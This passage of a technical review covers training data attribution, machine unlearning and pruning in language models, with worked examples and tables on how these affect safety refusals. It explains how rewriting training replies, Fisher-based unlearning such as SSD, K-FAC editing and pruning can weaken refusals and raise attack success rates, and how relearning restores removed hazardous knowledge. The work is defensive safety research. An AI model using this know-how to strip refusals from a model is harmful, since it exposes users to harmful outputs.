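The bad-advice data had a narrow subject and a strong effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, the refusals that OLMo2-7B learns from ordinary instruction data. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of examples that should most strengthen refusal and the 2.5% that should most weaken it, then changed those examples and retrained the model. The table gives safety scores on HarmBench, where higher is safer and the model trained on unchanged data scored 84.1%.

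| Change to the selected examples | Should strengthen refusal | Should weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double their weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite the replies to be safer | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewrite the replies to be less safe | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Influence functions are supposed to predict how deleting training examples or doubling their weight changes a model, but both predictions failed. Doubling the weight of examples that should strengthen refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of those that should weaken it made the model slightly safer, though these differences are small enough to be chance. Luo and colleagues found similarly inconsistent effects in four models when the target behaviour was declining to answer unanswerable questions.

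Rewriting replies to make them less safe had much larger effects. It did the most damage on HarmBench when the rewritten examples were those EK-FAC had selected as strengthening refusal, so the ranking found useful places to intervene. This advantage nearly disappeared on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, where the score fell to 33.4% after rewriting the selected examples and 34.6% after rewriting random ones.

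Rewriting the examples with safer replies, which should strengthen refusal, lowered the score on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 51.6% to 25.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because making the same replies less safe also gave exactly 25.2%.

Redundancy may explain the contrast with the bad-advice experiment. If thousands of other examples teach the same refusals, deleting 2.5% of the data barely changes the behaviour, however the examples are ranked. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a small, uniform data set, and even then the misalignment rate changed by only 5 to 10 points.

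Influential examples also don't have to contain the behaviour being traced. *Under the Influence* tested this by training small language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern, such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% contained the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. A list of influential examples for a refusal could also include many texts that contain no refusal, and a developer would have to retrain the model to learn whether they matter.

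### How much the curvature estimate matters

*Better Hessians Matter* tested whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives better attribution. The experiment used very small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. For each setting, the researchers retrained the network about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the results. More accurate matrices generally gave better predictions.

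However, the simplifications that added the most error to the matrix did not always harm attribution the most. For each step from the full Hessian to K-FAC, the table gives the percentage share of the total matrix error and of the total loss in attribution quality.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs: error / quality lost | After 1,000 epochs: error / quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with Gauss–Newton | 3.5 / 71.6 | 0.04 / 5.2 |
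| Drop interactions between layers | 6.7 / 13.1 | 8.3 / 47.0 |
| Replace each layer's block with EK-FAC | 29.6 / −2.3 | 50.7 / 8.7 |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60.2 / 17.6 | 41.0 / 39.2 |

Dropping the interactions between layers causes little matrix error, but after long training it accounted for nearly half of the loss in quality, though the total gap between methods was smaller by then. EK-FAC drops the same interactions, so it can't recover that loss. The experiment used no damping and discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, so it doesn't show how well the methods handle the flattest directions, where dividing by tiny eigenvalues does the most harm.

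The benefit of curvature is less clear in language models. Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than the cosine between gradients, which doesn't use the Fisher and runs much faster. *Under the Influence* found K-FAC the most consistent of three methods, but the eigenvalue correction that turns it into EK-FAC brought no clear improvement. The paper also compared these methods with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" perfectly, while the best influence method reached 30%. The influence methods did better than BM25 on most of the other tests.

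*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Scores based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words were mostly inconsistent with one another. Even the scores with and without the inverse Hessian had an average rank correlation near zero. Yet for a given query, a simple classifier could often use one score to predict which of two examples the other score would rank higher.

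Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on pairs while disagreeing on the full ranking. But a rank correlation also summarises agreement on pairs. If two methods order 75% of pairs the same way, Kendall's rank correlation is 0.5. A more likely explanation is that the two scores rank examples in the same order for some queries and in reverse for others. The correlations then cancel when averaged across queries, while the classifier, which is fitted separately to each query, can learn to reverse the order. If so, the choice of method could determine whether a developer removes the examples that harm refusals or the ones that support them.

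Schoenegger and Roth also checked which examples the methods treat as similar. Several methods, including plain gradient similarity, grouped safety refusals with replies about the model's knowledge cutoff. These replies may resemble refusals in form, but they have little to do with safety.

### Why the scores don't locate safety in the weights

An influence score is a sum over all the weights in the calculation. With the exact Fisher and no damping, the score doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised. In the two-reply model, a compliant reply has an influence of −1 whether the adjustable number is the refusal logit or the probability of refusal, because the change in the gradients exactly offsets the change in the Fisher. Two models could therefore store the same refusal behaviour in different weights and give every training example the same score. Damping removes this exact equality,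 but only because it depends on the scale of the weights, which has no particular connection to safety.

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so researchers can split an influence score by layer. Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, influence was spread about evenly across layers, with the middle layers responding to more abstract similarities. They included only the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a model's weights, and not attention. A layer's share of the score reflects how much the gradients of the training example and the behaviour match in that layer after division by the curvature, but not whether changing the layer would make the model comply with harmful requests.

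The retraining experiments can't show which weights cause misalignment either. Paulo and colleagues changed the training data and let every LoRA weight adapt, so their results are evidence about which examples cause it. The effect of those examples could depend on a few of the weights or on all of them.

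## Removing knowledge or behaviour from a trained model

Once a developer knows which training data caused a problem, the thorough remedy is to retrain the model without them. For a large language model that usually takes too much computation, so researchers look for ways to edit the finished weights instead, which is called machine unlearning. A successful edit removes the target knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest of the model working. Both results need to be measured, because scrambling every weight would achieve the first and doing nothing would achieve the second.

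Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without the target data. The retrained model may still answer some questions about the target correctly. For example, a classifier that has never seen a rocket may still label it a vehicle. A classifier that labels an aircraft a mushroom has learned to give a wrong answer, and an attacker can tell from this that someone edited it. Researchers therefore also run membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether it was trained on a given example. After unlearning, the attack should succeed about as often as it does on the retrained model.

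Even with a retrained model for comparison, a deletion can be hard to detect. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models and looked for signs that single examples were missing from the training data. For 7.8% of the examples in one test, the signs appeared only in a part of the internal state that the output layer doesn't read. They also tried 20 unlearning methods on a toy task with coloured shapes. Only retraining could remove any chosen combination of colour and shape while leaving the others intact.

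### Selective synaptic dampening

The best-known method that chooses weights by their Fisher values is selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed for image classifiers. They start from a crude idea, which is to delete every weight with any Fisher information on the data to forget. That would wreck the network, because most weights matter a little for almost everything. SSD instead looks for weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole:

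1. Compute the diagonal Fisher on the full training set, F_D, and store it. After this the developer can discard the training data.
2. Compute the diagonal Fisher on the forget set, F_f.
3. Select every weight for which F_f > α F_D, where α is a threshold.
4. Multiply each selected weight by λ F_D / F_f, or by 1 if that is smaller. Here λ is a dampening constant, unrelated to EWC's λ.

For example, a weight might have F_f = 0.5 and F_D = 0.02, with a threshold of 10 and a dampening constant of 1. The ratio F_f/F_D is 25, so SSD selects the weight and multiplies it by 0.04. If F_D were 0.1, the ratio would be 5 and SSD would leave the weight unchanged.

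The full training set includes the forget set, so the ratio can't exceed the size of the training set divided by the size of the forget set. It can reach 100 for a class that makes up 1% of the data, but only 10 for a class that makes up 10%, so with a threshold of 10 SSD would never select any weights for the larger class. Foster and colleagues present dampening as a more gradual alternative to pruning, but with these settings a weight loses nothing at a ratio of 9.9 and 90% of its value at 10.1.

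The table shows the results of making a ResNet-18 network forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Fisher Forgetting, which Aditya Golatkar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds random noise to every weight, with more noise on weights that matter more for the data to be forgotten than for the rest.

| Model | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Accuracy on rockets (%) | Rockets the attack takes for training data (%) | Time (seconds) |
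|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 93.40 | – |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1,805 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28,744 |
| SSD | 74.54 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 120 |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights and passed both tests. Forgetting 100 random images from CIFAR-10 is a much less informative test, because a method that did nothing would also have come close to the retrained network's accuracy on those images. The original network classified 95.3% of them correctly, the retrained network 94.1% and the SSD network 93.6%.

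Foster and colleagues searched for good settings on only two classes, rockets and a group of vehicles, and both are among the classes they report results for. Later results suggest the settings don't always transfer. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), using SSD with the same threshold to remove the class "baby" cut a ResNet's accuracy on the other classes to 44.05%. A vision transformer still had 36.89% accuracy on lamps after SSD was supposed to have removed that class.

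That second paper replaces the Fisher with the output-size score from Memory Aware Synapses, which needs no labels. This loss-free version did about as well as SSD overall and removed the lamps completely, so the comparison between two data sets seems to matter more than the use of Fisher information. With the loss-free version, any threshold from 5 to 25 removed the rockets and kept accuracy on the other classes between 74.7% and 76.1%. A threshold of 1 reduced that accuracy to 16.9%, and a threshold of 50 left 71.9% accuracy on rockets.

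### How much the starting model matters

SSD involves no deliberate randomness, so its developers ran it once per task and reported no variation. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested whether one run is enough. They trained the same network from 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained copy. If an experiment uses I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of its average result is

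(1/I) × (variance between trained models + variance between runs / J)

Repeating runs on the same model reduces only the variance between runs. For the published SSD code, the variance in accuracy on the remaining classes, averaged over the whole-class tasks, was 120 between trained models and 40 between runs on the same model. Mean accuracy therefore has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with ten runs on one model, and about 4 with one run on each of ten models. Estimating the mean to within one percentage point either way would take about 490 trained models on average, though far fewer for some classes.

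This makes many published comparisons hard to trust. In the rocket test, SSD's accuracy on the other classes was 1.2 points higher than that of a rival method that trains on random labels, but another training seed could easily change SSD's result by more than that. SSD's large lead over Fisher Forgetting is much more reliable.

SSD should also give the same result every time it runs on the same model, but the published code didn't. Lanyon and colleagues found that the code averages gradients over each batch before squaring them, so the result depends on how it shuffles the examples. This mistake changes which weights SSD selects. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 on every forget example and 0 on all others, and the forget set is 1% of the data. The correct ratio of the mean squared gradient on the forget set to that on all the data is 100. With batches of 64, the gradients in the forget set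 still average to 1, but those in mixed batches average close to 0 before the code squares them, so the ratio rises to about 3,900.

The original threshold of 10 was thus tuned to inflated ratios. Lanyon and colleagues kept it when they corrected the code, and the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class across trained models rose from 0.12 to 455, a standard deviation of 21 points. The corrected ratios probably often fell below the threshold, which would leave much of the model's knowledge of the class in place. The corrected loss-free version varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points on the remaining classes.

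Language models have the same problem. Across only five training seeds of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some methods' scores covered nearly the whole possible range on a benchmark about invented authors. Training each copy took about ten minutes, so there is little excuse for using one seed with small models.

### Inverse-Fisher updates and noise in language models

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, adapted two older ideas to language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Their Fisher Removal is the influence formula turned into an edit:

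new weights = θ + γ F⁻¹ ∇L_forget

F is an empirical Fisher on the data to keep, stored in small blocks, and ∇L_forget is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. The update makes the target text less likely and moves furthest in directions that hardly affect the other data. Their version of Fisher Forgetting only adds noise:

new weights = θ + c F^(−1/4) × random noise

This formula doesn't include the content of the forget set. The noise is largest where it least affects the model's outputs on the retained data.

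In one study, researchers trained GPT-Neo-125M on medical transcriptions and on emails, then gave it the first ten tokens of 128 texts from each set and counted how many texts it reproduced.

| Method | Medical texts | Emails | Time for medical texts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16 | 20 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 8 | 8 | 1,570 |
| Fisher Removal | 4 | 5 | 1,570 |
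| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 56,900 |

Gradient ascent moves the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. In a test that tried to remove 256 questions about physical common sense from OPT-1.3B, accuracy fell by 17.7 points with gradient ascent, 8.0 with Fisher Removal and 0.7 with Fisher Forgetting. But Fisher Forgetting hardly changed the model's performance on the 256 questions.

It isn't clear how much the Fisher contributes here. Gu and colleagues start their estimate from the identity matrix, which acts as a damping of 1. A single weight's squared gradient in a language model is normally far smaller than 1, so the inverse may barely change the gradient, and the noise may be almost equal on every weight. Fisher Removal also used a step size five times that of gradient ascent in the main comparison. Untargeted noise halved the recitation of medical texts, which suggests that memorised text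 is fragile. The K-FAC experiments below support this.

### A Fisher penalty for removing copyrighted text

In *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Fisher limits the edit instead of choosing it, much as it does in EWC. The researchers searched 500 well-known books for passages that Llama 3.1 8B reproduces, generated a different continuation for each, and trained the model to prefer the new one. To protect other abilities, they remove the part of each update that conflicts with a set of everyday instructions, and they add this penalty:

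λ Σ_i log(1 + (Δθ_i / ΔF_i)²), with ΔF_i = max(F_i on the passages − F_i on the data to keep, ε)

For the weight with Fisher values of 0.5 and 0.02, ΔF is 0.48, and the penalty for moving the weight by 0.1 is 0.04 before multiplication by λ. With the two values swapped and a floor ε of 0.001, the penalty for the same move is 9.2. Training can therefore alter weights that matter mainly for the copyrighted passages. Unlike SSD's ratio, this difference depends on scale. A weight with values of 0.0005 and 0.00002 also has a ratio of 25, but its difference is below the floor, so the penalty protects it as strongly as possible.

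SUV reduced the number of text chunks with an overlap score above 0.5 from 1,264 to 23, while MMLU fell only from 65.4% to 64.6%. It uses two safeguards, a gradient projection and a Fisher penalty, and with neither, MMLU fell to 54.9%. Either one seems to be enough to preserve general knowledge, since MMLU was 65.0% with only the projection and 64.9% with only the penalty. The Fisher penalty therefore doesn't seem necessary, and the average overlap with the books was lower with the projection alone than with both. Xu and colleagues say that removing the Fisher term greatly increased copying from news articles, but their table shows almost no change.

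### Deleting the flattest directions

All these methods need a list of what to forget or of what to keep. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppress recitation in general, without telling the edit which passages the model has memorised. They fit K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that keeps interactions between weights, on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. For each weight matrix W they then:

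1. Rewrite W along K-FAC's axes, as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, where U_G and U_A hold the eigenvectors for output gradients and inputs.
2. Rank the entries of C by curvature, the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Keep the highest-ranked entries until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.
4. Convert the result back to ordinary weights.

They applied this to two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The tests use training passages and historical quotations that the original model reproduced almost perfectly. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, while SVD truncation keeps the largest components of each matrix and ignores curvature.

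| Method | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

The K-FAC edit generalised to the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had trained only on the other kind of passage. But SVD truncation did about as well, so curvature added little in this model. Curvature helped more in the 1B version, where the K-FAC edit left 27.7% of quotations memorised and SVD truncation left 39.6%. The K-FAC edit still needs some memorised examples, because Merullo and colleagues used them to choose which layers to edit.

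The edit also harmed abilities other than recitation. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Rare facts suffered more than common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or was calculating with precise but narrowly used mechanisms.

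### Why SSD removes high values and K-FAC editing removes low ones

SSD shrinks weights with high Fisher values on the forget set, whereas the K-FAC edit deletes directions with low curvature. The two methods can still delete the same thing. For example, a model might have memorised one text out of 1,000, using a direction with a Fisher value of 1 on that text and 0 on the others, while a direction used for grammar has a value of 0.05 on every text. If the forget set is the memorised text, SSD would target the memory direction because its value there is high. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, that direction's value is only 0.001, so the K-FAC edit would delete it before the grammar direction.

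Averaged over all the texts, the memory's direction has a value of 0.001 and the grammar direction 0.05, so the K-FAC edit removes the memory. If a developer gives SSD the memorised text as its forget set, the ratio of the forget-set value to the average is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 for the memory and 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 for grammar, so SSD removes the memory too. SSD looks for directions that matter much more for the forget set than for the texts on average. The K-FAC edit uses only the average, so it also removes other things that few texts depend on, which is consistent with the damage to rare facts.

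Merullo and colleagues explain the low average by saying that the sharp directions of individual examples mostly cancel out. Strictly, averaging squared gradients dilutes them rather than cancelling them, so the more text the average covers, the flatter a single memorised example looks.

### Hazardous knowledge and later fine-tuning

Removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge is harder than removing a passage or an image class. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures such knowledge with multiple-choice questions and includes a test of SSD on Zephyr-7B. The benchmark's own method, CUT, pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text towards those of a novice and holds its states on other text in place. It doesn't use Fisher information. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

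| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |

SSD removed about a quarter of the model's above-chance score in hazardous biology, one of its two targets, and half of its above-chance score in general knowledge, which it should have kept. A higher threshold would probably have preserved more general knowledge but removed even less hazardous knowledge. SSD probably failed because a field of science shares most of its weights with ordinary reading and reasoning, so few weights have a high ratio, whereas an image class is much easier to separate.

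An edit can also pass both tests and then wear off. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring back knowledge that current methods seemed to have removed. Some methods last better than others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model edited with the paper's own method, JensUn, answered 3% of the questions it was meant to forget after fine-tuning, compared with 23% for RMU, the closest competitor. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed better when the unlearning procedure accounted for one fine-tuning task, school mathematics, and that the benefit carried over to other tasks.

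This work uses curvature, but not to choose which weights to edit. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses sharpness-aware training to seek a solution where the target stays forgotten even if the weights change slightly. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) computes the Fisher information layer by layer to examine how a model has changed after relearning. Neither shows how long an edit lasts when Fisher values are used to choose the weights.

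SSD's edits may survive unrelated fine-tuning, because SSD selects weights with relatively small gradients on general data, and ordinary training should move those weights slowly. But the gradients are measured before the edit and may change afterwards, and this reasoning doesn't apply to training on related material. Merullo and colleagues expect memories to resurface after further tuning of their edited models, and they don't claim to have removed them fully.

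### Would selection by ratio remove refusals?

SSD could weaken refusal even in a model that refuses confidently. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 99 times in 100, suppose that a single weight sets the refusal logit of 4.6. With replies drawn from the model, the weight's Fisher information on harmful prompts is 0.0099. If 1% of the general data are harmful prompts and the weight has no effect on the rest, its average over the general data is 0.000099, which is 100 times smaller. SSD would then multiply the weight by 0.01, and the refusal rate would fall to about 51%.

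EWC leaves this weight almost unprotected because its Fisher value is small. SSD can still detect it, because the same small number appears in both the numerator and the denominator of SSD's ratio. SSD could therefore be better than EWC for finding refusal weights, which is useful for research but dangerous in an edit meant to remove something else.

The outcome is worse if a developer tries to remove harmful answers by putting them in the forget set and refusals in the data to keep. The empirical Fisher of the refusal weight is 0.98 on recorded harmful answers and 0.0001 on recorded refusals, a ratio of about 9,800. SSD would therefore shrink the weight almost to zero, and the model would give *more* harmful answers. The squared gradient measures how strongly the weight affects those answers, but not whether it promotes or prevents them. The sign test in IRR, the repair method that resets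 unsafe changes, addresses this kind of error.

The choice of data can reduce the risk. With replies drawn from the model and a threshold of 10, the refusal weight is safe if harmful prompts make up at least a tenth of the general data, because its ratio then can't exceed 10. Using scientific papers instead of harmful requests as the forget set should also help, because papers don't prompt refusals. But a weight that helps the model recognise a dangerous subject might matter for both the knowledge and the refusal, and SSD can't separate two functions of one weight.

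K-FAC editing uses no forget set but carries a similar risk. If only one general text in 1,000 involves a refusal, averaging reduces the refusal weight's Fisher from 0.0099 to about 0.00001, and the edit could delete the weight as if it stored a rare memory. The SSD experiments used image classifiers or tested knowledge and fluency, and the K-FAC experiments measured recitation, facts and reasoning. A developer who uses either method on a chat model should therefore measure the attack success rate before and after the edit, even if the target is unrelated to safety.

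## Pruning a model without losing its refusals

Pruning deletes weights, usually by setting them to zero, to make a model smaller or faster. At 50% sparsity, half the weights have been deleted. Fisher information can estimate how much each deletion will change the model's replies, but only on the kind of prompts used to compute it. If those prompts include no harmful requests, the weights behind refusals can look unimportant.

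### The cost of deleting a weight

Setting weight i to zero changes it by −w_i. If the other weights stay the same, the formula ½ dᵀFd reduces to

cost_i = ½ F_ii w_i²

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a Fisher value of 4 raises the loss by an estimated 0.02, and deleting a weight of 1 with a Fisher value of 0.01 raises it by an estimated 0.005. Fisher pruning would therefore remove the second weight, while magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, would remove the first. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced a score of this form in 1990, using second derivatives of the loss instead of Fisher values.

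The full matrix gives a more accurate cost because it lets the remaining weights compensate. Minimising ½ dᵀFd with d_i fixed at −w_i gives

cost_i = w_i² / (2 (F⁻¹)_ii)

and the remaining weights change by the same formula that IRR uses after it resets a weight. In the earlier pair of interacting weights, that adjustment cut the cost of removing one weight's contribution from 0.5 to about 0.01, because the other took over its work. If both weights start at 1, the second rises to 1.99, and deleting it as well then costs 1.98. A pruning method that computes all its scores once, at the start, could therefore delete both a weight and its backup.

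Both formulas also assume small changes, and deleting a large weight is a big change. If a single weight of 4.6 sets the refusal logit in the two-reply model, deleting it makes the model comply with half of harmful requests. The true Fisher underestimates that damage by a factor of six, as before, and the empirical Fisher from recorded refusals underestimates it by a factor of about 600.

### SNIP and Wanda

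Most safety studies use other scores. SNIP multiplies a weight by its gradient. If g is the gradient of a recorded reply's log-likelihood, then w × g is a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight would change that log-likelihood, and

SNIP score = average of |w × g|

empirical Fisher cost = ½ × average of (w × g)²

SNIP thus averages the absolute value of w × g over the examples, while Fisher pruning takes half the average of its square. If a weight's w × g has the same size on every example, its Fisher pruning score is half the square of its SNIP score, so both methods rank such weights in the same order. The rankings can differ when a weight matters a lot on only a few examples. Suppose w × g is 1 on every example for weight A, while for weight B it is 4 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest. The SNIP scores are 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so SNIP deletes B first. The Fisher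 pruning scores are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so Fisher pruning deletes A first.

Evidence about SNIP is therefore relevant to the diagonal Fisher but can't settle how well the diagonal Fisher works. The two methods share some faults, since both ignore the sign of the gradient and, when the recorded replies are refusals, both give low scores to the weights that produce confident refusals.

Wanda needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

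Wanda score = |w| × ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the input over the calibration tokens. Since a weight's gradient is its input a times the output gradient s, Wanda amounts to Fisher pruning without s. It measures how much a deletion changes the layer's output, whether or not that affects the reply. This is a disadvantage in general, but it means that a confident refusal doesn't lower the score. SparseGPT, another common method, uses the full-matrix formula with products of inputs in place of the Fisher, so it ignores s too.

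### Why the calibration data matter

If only one calibration text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, averaging dilutes the refusal weight's Fisher value, as it does in K-FAC editing, and the estimated increase in loss from pruning the weight is about 0.0001. For a small grammar weight of 0.1, with a Fisher value of 0.05 on every text, the estimated increase is 0.00025. Fisher pruning would therefore delete the refusal weight first, and the damage would not appear on the other 999 texts. Wanda has a similar problem if the refusal weight's input is active only on harmful requests, because it would measure that input as only 3% as large as one that is always active.

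*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used Wanda to delete half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the weights on ordinary instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful prompts rose from 4% to 23%, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 82.17% before and after. An exact tie is suspicious after so large a change. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by six points and the ASR rose from 0% to 6%, so pruning can reduce utility as well as safety.

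*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared two calibration sets for pruning two chat models to 50% sparsity with Wanda. One set contained Alpaca instructions without safety-related prompts, and the other contained harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the ASR in percent on 100 AdvBench prompts, first as written, then with adversarial suffixes (strings that attackers optimise to break refusals), then with altered sampling settings and no chat formatting. The last column gives each model's average accuracy on five reasoning and reading tests.

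| Model | Calibration data | As written | With suffixes | Altered sampling | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Not pruned | 16 | 9 | 27 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions | 17 | 24 | 32 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusals | 17 | 13 | 26 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not pruned | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions | 4 | 13 | 12 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 1 | 4 | 8 | 61.4 |

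Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage and lowered average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. But the calibration prompts also came from AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of harmful requests. The refusals replaced the general instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixture of the two would do.

In principle, including more harmful requests in the calibration set should help. If they make up half the set instead of a thousandth, the refusal weight's Fisher value rises 500-fold. A developer who uses Fisher information should still sample the replies from the model instead of using recorded refusals.

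Chhabra and Khalili explain the loss of safety differently. In each model they found one direction in the internal states that controls refusal, and they attribute the damage to a shift in that direction. Pruning shifted it a lot, while quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, hardly moved it (the cosine with the original direction was at least 0.99). However, their comparison of calibration sets conflicts with this explanation. In Llama 2, calibrating on refusals shifted the direction more than calibrating on instructions did (cosines of 0.35 and 0.54), yet it produced the safer model. Llama 3 shows the same pattern, with cosines of 0.73 and 0.90.

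Their remedy strengthens the original direction in one layer of the pruned model, which also makes that layer less sparse. It uses activations (the model's internal states), not Fisher information. For the Llama 2 model calibrated on instructions, it lowered the attack success rate with suffixes by 41% in relative terms.

### Restoring a few deleted weights

Hierarchical Safety Realignment (HSR), the method that Li, Yi and colleagues propose, puts some deleted weights back. They developed it for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It has three steps:

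1. Nearly switch off one attention head at a time (a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens), and measure how far the internal states on harmful inputs move. Keep the few heads with the largest effect.
2. Score the weights in those heads twice, once on harmful inputs with refusals and once on harmless inputs with helpful answers.
3. Restore each deleted weight that ranks high for safety and only just missed the cut for utility. At 50% sparsity, for instance, these could be weights in the top 35% for safety and between the top 50% and the top 70% for utility.

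The first step uses activations. The second can use SNIP, Wanda or SparseGPT, so only the SNIP version relies on a Fisher-type score. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about seven billion weights, at 50% sparsity. The ASR is the average over two sets of about 500 harmful prompts each, and utility is the average over two tests of image understanding.

| Pruning score | ASR after pruning (%) | ASR after HSR (%) | Utility after pruning | Utility after HSR |
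|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 6.36 | 4.17 | 88.74 | 88.76 |
| Wanda | 14.47 | 11.02 | 88.56 | 88.57 |
| SparseGPT | 3.10 | 2.68 | 87.26 | 87.25 |

The unpruned model had an ASR of 1.88% and a utility of 90.76. HSR recovered between 27% and 49% of the lost safety by restoring 2 to 15 of every million deleted weights. In five other models pruned with Wanda, it recovered between 15% and slightly more than 100% of the lost safety.

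The choice of pruning score mattered more than the repair. Pruning with SNIP led to less than half the ASR of pruning with Wanda, at almost the same utility, although both used only harmless data to choose which weights to delete. This fits the idea that gradients help find weights that affect replies. But SparseGPT, which uses no gradients, had the lowest ASR and lost only about 1.5 points more utility than SNIP. Results from one model at one sparsity can't show which score is generally safer.

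It is also unclear whether HSR finds weights that are specific to safety. In Qwen2-VL at 60% sparsity, it lowered the ASR only from 27.1% to 25.6% while raising utility from 48.2 to 63.4, so the weights it restored evidently mattered for a lot besides refusals. Restoring whole heads worked less well than restoring selected weights, which Li, Yi and colleagues take as evidence that some weights harm safety. But the differences were only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, or two replies and one reply out of 500. They also don't report the obvious control of restoring the same number of random weights in the same heads.

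A related experiment gives some reason for doubt. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical for safety and removed them from a model at 50% sparsity. The model then gave genuine refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when random components were removed instead.

Developers can also prepare a model before anyone prunes it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually delete the neurons most important for safety as they fine-tune a model, so that further training rebuilds refusals in the rest of it. This lowered the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. The method makes models more robust to attackers who prune safety neurons, but ordinary compression may delete different weights.

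### Choosing what to prune for each prompt

Some methods choose which weights to skip for each batch of prompts instead of deleting weights permanently. Probe Pruning runs a small part of the batch a few layers ahead to estimate which channels (the inputs to a weight matrix) the batch needs, and skips the others. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) introduces Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which adds a check for harmful requests. AAPP compares the batch's activations with stored averages from harmful and harmless prompts. If they are more like the harmful ones, it first keeps the 30% of channels that are most active on harmful prompts, then chooses the rest of the channels to keep by the usual score. That score combines squared weights with squared activations, much as Wanda does, and no part of AAPP uses the Fisher information.

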